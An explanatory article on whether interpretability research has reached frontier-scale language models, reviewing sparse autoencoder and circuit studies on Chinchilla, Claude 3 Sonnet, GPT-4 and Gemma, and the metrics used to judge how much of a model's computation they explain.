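# What would count as interpretability reaching frontier scale

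## What interpretability is and why its scaling is disputed

Interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal workings, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its outputs. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to identify the steps by which a network turns a given input into an output. Most interpretability work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and much of its urgency comes from worries about safety. A developer who understood a model's internals might catch a dangerous tendency that no test had provoked. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the methods can work on frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

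Such research is needed because no programmer writes the rules these models follow. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), explained on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that a language model is closer to something grown than to something written. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, until it performs well, without giving developers an account of how it works.

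### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. A second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), contains the neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron multiplies the vector's entries by its own learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, changes a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The MLP converts the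 neurons' outputs back into a vector, adds it to the one it received, and passes the total to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that a researcher can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input.

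The numbers come without labels, and they are hard to label neuron by neuron because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A researcher who sees that neuron activate learns very little about what the model is processing.

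### Features and superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept, and a direction is a fixed proportion among the activations.

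Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, the pair means "dog". If A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it means "apple". The five concepts' pairs of values form a pentagon. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, the combined activations may look like "apple". The scheme is therefore useful only if few concepts are present at once, which is mostly true of text, since most passages have nothing to do with DNA or Hebrew.

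A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right about A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

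### The one-layer model of 2023

If the concepts lie along directions, the task is to find the directions. The tool that Bricken and colleagues used is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**) **d**₁ + f₂(**x**) **d**₂ + …

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, and **b** is a constant offset. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, which are always zero or positive, and its decoder adds up the directions, each scaled by its strength. Training penalises the squared gap between **x** and its reconstruction, and also the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder has to represent each input with a handful of features.

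The Anthropic team tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion recorded activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mix of non-English languages, so a researcher examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

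The Arabic feature was hand-picked, as the team acknowledged. For a fairer sample, one of the authors scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron got 0, meaning that he could not even form a guess about what it represented. The median score for features was 12, where the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. That is one person's judgement, but an automated check pointed the same way. Given a written explanation, Claude picked out the tokens that a feature promotes with 74% accuracy, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. (Whether neurons deserve such low marks came into dispute in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.)

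A feature could still be a pattern in the data that the model never uses. Researchers test for this by steering, which means changing an activation and observing the output. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from one to ten, which it would normally continue predictably, and held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that matched the feature's label. This is decent evidence because the autoencoder had learned only from the activations, not from their effect on the output.

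To measure how much of the layer their features captured, the team also replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated the loss recovered, the share of the layer's contribution to prediction that remains after the replacement. It was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for the most generous run, which had 131,072. Bricken and colleagues warned against relying on these figures. They expect each further part of the loss to take more and more features to explain, and some features that contribute to the loss recovered have no clear meaning.

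### Circuits and probes

A dictionary of features lists the parts of a model, but explaining a computation also requires knowing how those parts connect. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives an example from image recognition, in which features for windows, a car body and wheels feed into a feature for cars. An explanation of this kind is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation the model actually performs. An explanation based on windows and wheels might fit every photograph tested and still be wrong about the mechanism.

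Probing is a much more limited method. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. A later post on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons. The researcher feeds it text about cats in various contexts, averages the activations, gets (0.8, 0, 0.35) and treats this as the cat direction. New text counts as cat-related if its activations point in roughly the same direction. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the cat direction, where 1 is a perfect match, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) has a similarity of 0.10, so the probe flags only the first text. A probe detects only the property the researcher chose, in contexts like those in the training texts. It also reveals almost nothing about how the model would answer a hard veterinary question.

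### Why scale became the worry

The one-layer transformer's makers described it as very weak. The systems that matter for safety are vastly larger. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, at 307,200 neurons, 600 times the one-layer model's 512, and frontier models at millions.

Bricken and colleagues named the application of sparse autoencoders to frontier models as one of the most important open questions, and they expected it to be expensive. For a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would have a million features. Each feature would need 10,000 weights in the encoder and another 10,000 in the decoder, for a total of about 20 billion parameters. Many of the features would be rare, so the autoencoder might need a good part of the original training text to find them. The team thought it plausible that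 the autoencoder could cost more than the model under study. Handling the data was already hard in their own study, which involved only 512 neurons. By the time of that work, the team had 100 terabytes of training data for its autoencoders, and shuffling it took days, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), which Anthropic published after its first attempt on a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

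Even with enough funding, someone would still have to read the million features and work out what they do together. Language models can do some of the reading, but Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large model to simulate 100,000 features from their written explanations, on one passage of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. It was also unclear whether results from a one-layer model would carry over to deep models. A feature in a one-layer model acts almost directly on the output, so its effect is easy to check, whereas a feature in a deep model acts through every layer above it. The case for expecting equally clean features in deep models was partly conjecture.

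The authors were still hopeful because what remained looked to them increasingly like an engineering problem, which large AI companies are good at solving. Many people shared this hope. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field, followed by a slump in 2024 and 2025 as researchers grew confused and disappointed.

### What "never scale" leaves open

Because of that disappointment, people often say some version of "interpretability will never scale to frontier models". As it stands, this claim is too vague for evidence to settle, because it doesn't specify which method, which model, how much the method has to explain, or for what purpose.

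The size of the problem depends heavily on the method. On the layer of 10,000 neurons, a linear probe needs about 10,000 weights and the sparse autoencoder needs 20 billion, two million times as many. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* reports that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, doubted that anyone will ever interpret what happens inside neural networks and thought the obstacles were fundamental. But he allowed that researchers may get some interesting clues, and a probe that works on a very large model could be one.

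Which models count as "frontier" changes over time. A model that led the field in 2024 is well behind in late 2026, so whether a result on it counts as a frontier result depends on the date chosen. The word "never" also extends the claim to models that nobody has built.

Skeptics set different standards for how much a method must explain. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recalls a conjecture from 2024 that neural networks may "never be perfectly explainable", which would still allow a method to explain a great deal about them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the possibility that a terabyte-sized model has no explanation short enough for people to grasp. A perfect explanation that ran to a million pages would meet the first standard but fail the second.

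*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) collects the objections Potts hears as a researcher in the field. Some skeptics believe that no meaningful interpretation is possible. Others object that interpretability has not led to better models, which Potts thinks is unfair, or that it has not made AI safer, which he largely concedes as of August 2025. Because these objections are distinct, someone could consistently believe that interpretability will scale as a science but fail as a safety tool.

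"Scale" can be read in three ways. On the size reading, an interpretability method scales if researchers can run it on a frontier-size model and get recognisable results. On the coverage reading, it scales if it explains most of what a frontier model computes. On the decision reading, it scales if findings about a frontier model's internals change what the developer or a regulator does about safety.

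Suppose a company trains a sparse autoencoder on its newest model and gets a million features. Its researchers look through a few hundred, find one for tax law and one for sarcasm, and confirm that turning up the sarcasm feature makes the model's replies sarcastic. The company describes this work in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. It then releases the model on the planned date with the planned safeguards. The disputed sentence is now false on the size reading, since one success refutes a "never". This case doesn't refute it on the decision reading, and it will turn out to be true if every later case goes the same way. On the coverage reading, nobody can tell yet whether it is true, because the number of features isn't enough to work out what share of the model's computation they account for.

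## Running a method on a frontier-size model

The size reading is the easiest of the three to satisfy, but it needs a tighter definition before we can check published cases against it. The definition has to include cost, because nearly any method could run on any model with an unlimited budget. A method scales in this sense if researchers can run it on a frontier-size model at an affordable cost and get the kind of results it gave on small models. "Affordable" can mean well below the cost of training the model. Bricken and colleagues feared in 2023 that a sparse autoencoder might be too expensive by this standard.

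What counts as "results of the kind it gave on small models" depends on the method. A sparse autoencoder should find features that each respond to one concept and change the model's output in the expected way when researchers steer them. Circuit analysis should find a small set of components that together produce some behaviour. Neither requires researchers to explain most of the model.

The size reading is separate from the claim that models get easier or harder to interpret as they grow, though people often confuse the two. Suppose each new generation of models needs a dictionary that costs ten times as much as the last one, and developers keep paying for it. The models are getting harder to interpret, even though the method has run on every one of them. Knowing the trend helps forecast whether a method will run on the next model, but one successful run on a large model gives very little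 evidence about the trend.

### A multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

By July 2023, most circuit analysis had been done on tiny models. One well-known study, for example, had traced a grammatical skill in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. Chinchilla no longer led the field by then, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier.

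Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, a skill that smaller models in the family lack. When asked for the letter of the right answer, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%, while the 7-billion version scored 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. The smaller model did slightly better, at 32%, when the team scored it on the text of the answers instead, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. The team set out to explain how the large model gets from knowing an answer to giving its letter, and did not address how it knows the answer.

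Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with one MLP and 64 attention heads. (An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention block.) That makes 5,200 components. The vector that reaches the end of the model is the sum of what all of them have added, so the direct contribution of any one component to the token scores is

Δ = **W** **f** / r

where **f** is the component's output, **W** is the matrix that converts the final vector into scores, and r is a scaling factor that the model applies at the end. A single run on a prompt gives Δ for every component at once, which helps to explain why the method was practical on such a large model. The team averaged the results over 128 prompts and found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter.

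A direct contribution might still be misleading, since later components could cancel it. The team therefore used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different correct letters, copied the outputs of the 45 components from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It mostly did, and the copied outputs recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen questions.

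Some of the 45 were what the team called "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its score. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the part of these heads that finds the letter to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that the three dimensions stood for "the Nth item in a list", which was only partly right. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the compressed heads recovered between a third and a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

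The methods for finding the components still worked at 70 billion parameters, but the attempt to say what the components represent gave mixed results. This is a narrow success if frontier scale is defined by model size. The work covers one step of one skill, and the team treated each MLP as a single unit without looking at the neurons inside.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Circuit analysis of this kind starts from a behaviour researchers choose. Sparse autoencoders don't need a chosen behaviour, which made them attractive for large models, but in 2023 they had worked only on small ones. In May 2024, eight months after the one-layer study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then the middle model in Anthropic's product range.

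The team examined the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, halfway through the model. The stream has fewer entries than an MLP has neurons, so studying it takes less compute. The team also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token.

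The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. To avoid wasting money on the largest run, the team first trained many smaller autoencoders and measured how the loss changed. The loss fell roughly as a power law in computing power, and they used this pattern to choose how long to train the 34-million-feature version. Even so, 65% of the features in that version were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones.

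The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in code is better evidence that the method finds abstract concepts. It responds to division by zero and to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning the feature up made Claude produce a false error message for a correct program, and turning it far down made Claude give the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. As far as anyone knows, Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had no comparable feature, because a model that weak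 can't work out what programs do.

Templeton and colleagues also showed features taking part in a chain of reasoning. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched features off one at a time to see which ones mattered for the answer, Sacramento. The five that mattered most were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so anyone who looked only at the strongest activations would probably have missed it.

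The team admitted that this example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features only described the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in layers it hadn't studied. The bridge and the code errors were hand-picked too. For a fairer comparison, the team drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, write an explanation of each and use it to predict new activations. The predictions were significantly more accurate for the features than for the neurons.

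These results meet the definition about as well as one could ask. The features resemble those found in 2023 but are richer, and steering them works. The cost is harder to judge, because Anthropic disclosed neither the model's size nor the experiment's price, and left the units off some of the graphs. Outsiders can infer that Anthropic could afford to run the method on a single layer, since it paid to do so.

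### GPT-4

OpenAI published its own attempt a few weeks later. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. They too studied the residual stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model.

Much of Gao and colleagues' work went into making autoencoders more reliable and reducing the compute they need. The usual penalty on the features' total strength has the side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero. They replaced it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the others to zero. To prevent dead features, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a training term that makes dead features help reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without these measures, up to 90%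 of the features died in their tests, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4.

The features were less impressive than the engineering. Many had patterns a reader could quickly recognise, and on a set of 61 simple classification tasks, the best single features in the GPT-4 autoencoders did better than individual entries of the residual stream. But the team reported that a large fraction of randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic, meaning that one feature still responded to unrelated things. They hoped that better techniques and larger autoencoders would fix this. They also fed GPT-4 only 64 tokens of context at a time, which they acknowledged might be too short for its most interesting behaviour to appear. They ran several of their more detailed tests of feature quality on GPT-2 small, a far weaker model.

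GPT-4 is a stronger case than Claude 3 Sonnet because it was OpenAI's flagship for more than a year, whereas Sonnet was never the largest Claude 3 model. It is a weaker case because the results only partly resemble those from small models, and a skeptic could fairly say that the method ran on GPT-4 but did not yet work well there.

Gao and colleagues' data also give a rough estimate of how training compute grows with the number of features. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder with n features rose approximately as n^0.65. Compute per token is proportional to n, so total compute rises as n^1.65, and an autoencoder with ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute to train. The team expects this pattern to break eventually because there would be too little text per feature to learn from. Compute would then rise even faster.

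### Every layer of a smaller model

Both of these projects examined one layer. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released autoencoders for many more layers of smaller models, the open-weight Gemma 2 family. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers all 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, with autoencoders in each layer for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it covers only the residual stream, at three of the 46 layers.

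The main release contains over 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million features, although many of the features probably overlap. Producing it took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its large 2020 model. Lieberum and colleagues also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing the activations was still far cheaper than rerunning the models to train each autoencoder.

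None of the Gemma 2 models came close to the frontier, so Gemma Scope can't settle whether interpretability has reached frontier scale in model size. It does show how resource-intensive wide coverage is. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter one, which suggests that even Google's researchers had to limit their coverage to save resources. Tracing a computation through a whole model requires every layer, so one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet isn't enough.

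Later public releases have mostly followed the Gemma pattern. Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). It adds transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what an MLP does to its input and make it easier to connect features across layers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at one of China's largest technology companies, used 14 GPUs to produce sparse autoencoders for three models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They covered every layer of the versions with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion version. Two years after Gemma Scope, they still described full sets for large models as highly resource-intensive. The partial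 coverage reflects their budget more than any limit of the method, but most researchers outside the big laboratories have similar budgets.

### Which models count as frontier

"Frontier" refers to capability. The size reading adds a condition on size because the obstacles that worried people in 2023 (cost, the number of features, and network depth) grow with model size. Most cases meet both conditions or neither. The difficult cases are those that meet only one, or where the answer depends on the date.

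Claude 3 Sonnet is the most debatable case. Anthropic's researchers called it medium-sized, and they used Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model from the same family, to grade their features. Sonnet fails if "frontier" means the single best model, but that standard seems too strict. Sonnet was a leading company's commercial product and far closer to Opus than to the one-layer transformer, and nobody has suggested an obstacle that would appear specifically between Sonnet and Opus. Whether Sonnet counts also matters less given the GPT-4 study.

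A trillion-parameter open model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, has the opposite problem, because it is frontier-size and anyone with enough hardware can examine it, but the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Success on such a model counts fully against doubts about cost and engineering, although the parameter count somewhat overstates the difficulty because these models typically use only a small share of their parameters on each token. Success counts for less against the doubt that more capable models think in ways that are harder to read. The 2026 audits of neurons in Qwen and Kimi models are open to this objection.

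The date matters because the frontier moves faster than research does. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024 and published its study of the model on 21 May, eleven weeks later. In between, OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-4o. The GPT-4 study came out about fifteen months after GPT-4. Requiring a model to be at the frontier on the day of publication would exclude a lot of research for reasons unrelated to the method. It is fairer to use the date on which the researchers recorded the activations. By that standard GPT-4 has a good claim to count, since Gao and colleagues still called it a frontier model in June 2024.

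However, fifteen months is far too long for anyone who hopes to use interpretability to check a new model before its release. Developers have since become faster. In 2026, researchers ran natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models available.

### Which doubts the cases settle

According to Templeton and colleagues, a major concern before their Claude 3 Sonnet study was that sparse autoencoders might not scale feasibly to state-of-the-art models. That concern, in its simple form, has been refuted, as has the claim that interpretability will never run on a frontier-size model. In 2024, two companies trained autoencoders with millions of features on large commercial models, and at least one of them got features as clear as those from a toy model.

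A more specific doubt was whether steering would still have a sensible effect in a deep model. The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features are in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with half the model's layers after them, and steering them had the effects you would expect from their labels. Steering also worked on nontrivial concepts.

The doubt about computing power remains, but it now concerns finding all of a model's features rather than training a large dictionary for one layer. Bricken and colleagues had worried about the computing power needed for a dictionary of a million features for a single layer, and Anthropic soon trained one with 34 million. But Templeton and colleagues thought this was probably still orders of magnitude short of all the features in that layer. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of 2024 would take much more computing power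 than training Claude had taken, which they called untenable.

No one solved how to read the results, either. The Anthropic team had too many features to inspect, so they searched for interesting ones by giving the model a suitable prompt and seeing which features became active. This works if researchers know what they are looking for, but it is less reliable for finding a dangerous tendency that nobody has thought of.

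These studies also leave Yoshua Bengio's broader doubt unanswered. He expressed it after all of them except the later releases for small models, and he allowed for clues like a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. His objection was about understanding the whole model, and no number of successful runs on single layers would answer it.

### Whether larger models are harder to interpret

The evidence on how interpretability changes with model size is thinner, and the best of it for ordinary language models comes from the OpenAI study. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active features per token held fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. By this measure, models get harder to interpret as they grow, but the measure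 covers only reconstruction. A larger model might be harder to decompose and still have clearer concepts.

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is often quoted in this debate. The study tested whether people who had seen images that strongly activated a unit in an image-recognition network could predict which new images would activate it. Across nine networks, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and none of the modern networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested individual units of vision models, and researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because individual units are hard to read. It also measured whether interpretability improves with scale, not whether a method can work on a large model, so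 it doesn't conflict with the later successes on Claude and GPT-4.

The most optimistic claim about trend comes from a company that sells the solution. In August 2026, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reported that interpretability improves with scale in models built for the purpose. Guide Labs labels its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserts a "concept module" between the body of the model and the final step that produces token scores. The module splits the model's internal vector **h** into three parts:

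**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** contains the labelled concepts, **u** contains further concepts the model learned on its own, and **ε** is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. The model trains together with the module, so it learns from the start to represent information in this form. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, have to recover concepts from a model that was not trained to keep them separate.

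The company trained two families of such models, over three orders of magnitude of computing power, and measured how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, how well it keeps labelled and learned concepts apart, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how closely the concepts match their human labels. All four improved with computing power. To separate the effects of size and data, Guide Labs fitted each measure m to the formula

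m(P, D) = e ± (A P^−α + B D^−β)

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that the measure approaches at very large scale. The exponents α and β show how fast it gets there. More parameters mainly improved the detection and separation of concepts, while more data mainly improved the match with human labels. The formula explained between 62% and 94% of the variation among the models, depending on the measure, compared with 49% to 75% for a formula based on total computing power alone.

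Guide Labs then compared forecasts from its small models with results from its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Three of the four measures were close to the forecast, and the separation of concepts was better than forecast. Most claims about trend have had less testing than this. But Guide Labs, the vendor, designed the model, the measures and the test, and 8 billion parameters is the size of a small Gemma. The measures also concern the concept module, which ordinary models don't have. To benefit from these laws, the developer of Claude or GPT would have to train a new model using Guide Labs' method and accept any loss in performance.

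## Measuring how much of a model's computation is explained

A method can run on a frontier model and still explain very little about it. The coverage reading requires explaining most of the model's computation, so applying it requires a way to measure the total.

Researchers have not agreed on a total against which to measure how much of a model's computation is explained. They could count its arithmetic operations, but no one wants an explanation of each multiplication. Counting concepts would be more relevant, but Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, didn't know how they would recognise a complete set, and wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. Guide Labs' purpose-built models have a natural total because their token scores are exact sums, but that total covers only the final step and omits how the rest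 of the model arrived at its concepts.

As stand-ins, researchers have measured how much of the variation in activations a dictionary reproduces, how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, how many known concepts have a matching feature, or on how many prompts someone can trace the model's steps. The score depends heavily on the measure. For example, OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on one measure of predictive performance and about 10% on another.

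### Variance explained

The simplest measure compares the activations with their reconstruction. If **x** is an activation vector, **x̂** is the autoencoder's version of it, and **x̄** is the average vector over many tokens, then

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / Σ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

where both sums run over a large sample of tokens. An autoencoder that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. All three of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65.

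Variance is a poor guide to importance, so explaining 65% of it at the middle layer doesn't necessarily mean explaining most of what matters there. If the direction that separates a refusal from an answer accounts for 1% of the variance, a dictionary could miss that direction completely and still explain 99% of the variance.

A perfect reconstruction score wouldn't guarantee understanding. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with only one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation by having a separate direction for each vector that occurs. This dictionary would be a lookup table whose entries are as hard to read as the activations themselves.

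Their scaling data for GPT-4 also suggest that larger dictionaries won't get all the way to 100%. They fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, which depends on the number of features n and the number active on each token. With 128 active features, it comes to roughly

unexplained share ≈ 2.1 n^−0.22 + 0.18

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. A dictionary of 16 million features would leave about 23% of the variance unexplained, a billion features would leave about 20%, and no dictionary would leave less than 18%. Allowing more active features lowers this floor slightly but makes each reconstruction harder to interpret. An extrapolation to infinitely many features deserves little trust, but the team, who hadn't been sure there should be a floor, found that including one made the formula fit substantially better. They suggested that the activations might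 contain unstructured noise, or structure other than sparse features.

### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

Loss recovered, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, avoids the problem of unimportant variance because it is based on the model's output. It compares the damage that the reconstruction does to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero, which researchers call ablation:

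loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_explained is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated is its loss with the activations removed. For hypothetical losses of 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0, respectively, the loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.7 / 10.0, or 97%.

That sounds like near-complete coverage, until we ask what a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.3 costs. Language models improve slowly with training compute. Suppose that loss falls as compute C to the power −0.05, ignoring the part of the loss that no model could remove. Then the same loss of 2.3 would come from a model trained on this share of the original compute:

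C_explained / C_model = (2.3 / 2.0)^(−1/0.05) = 1.15^(−20) ≈ 0.06

The same reconstruction both "recovers 97% of the loss" and performs like a model trained with about 6% of the compute. The 97% is high mainly because it is measured against a loss of 12.0, which is so poor that almost any reconstruction would score well.

Each figure also depends on choices unrelated to the dictionary. If the researchers replaced the activations with their average instead of zero, and L_ablated were 6.0, the loss recovered would fall to 92.5%. If loss scaled as compute to the power −0.1, the equivalent compute would rise from 6% to 25%.

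The real figures for GPT-4 show the same gap. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they put this number in a footnote because they distrusted it. The score uses zeroing the residual stream at that layer as its baseline. Zeroing wrecks the model because the stream contains everything the earlier layers have worked out, so even a very poor explanation gets a high score. They preferred to say that GPT-4 with the reconstruction had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a general audience, gives only the compute figure.

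The 98.2% for GPT-4 and the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their main dictionary in 2023 use baselines that are too different to show that GPT-4 is better explained than a one-layer toy model. Bricken and colleagues' baseline removed a single MLP, and information about the text could still reach the output without passing through it.

The 10% figure describes a model with only one reconstructed layer. The other layers ran as usual and remained unexplained, so the figure is closer to a measure of the performance lost through one imperfect reconstruction than of how much of the whole model was explained. It also doesn't mean that OpenAI had explained a tenth of GPT-4, because more compute improves performance with steeply diminishing returns, and nobody knows how understanding relates to either.

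The compute figure is useful because it suggests which abilities the reconstruction might lose. The last 90% of training compute accounts for much of the difference between a frontier model and a weaker one. It is plausible that the reconstruction damages the most recently acquired skills first, though the loss alone can't show this. If it does, the unexplained part contains the abilities that safety researchers most want to understand.

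### How many known concepts have a feature

Another approach is to pick concepts the model has clearly learned and check whether the dictionary has features for them. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists" would be too broad, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" would make it just specific enough to count.

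Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then looked for a pattern in which concepts were missing, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared about once every N tokens, or slightly less often. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept had an even chance if it appeared roughly once every 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance.

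The number of live features grew more slowly than the size of the dictionary. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest of the three dictionaries, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary, with 34 million features, was eight times the size of the middle one, with 4 million, but had only about four times as many live features.

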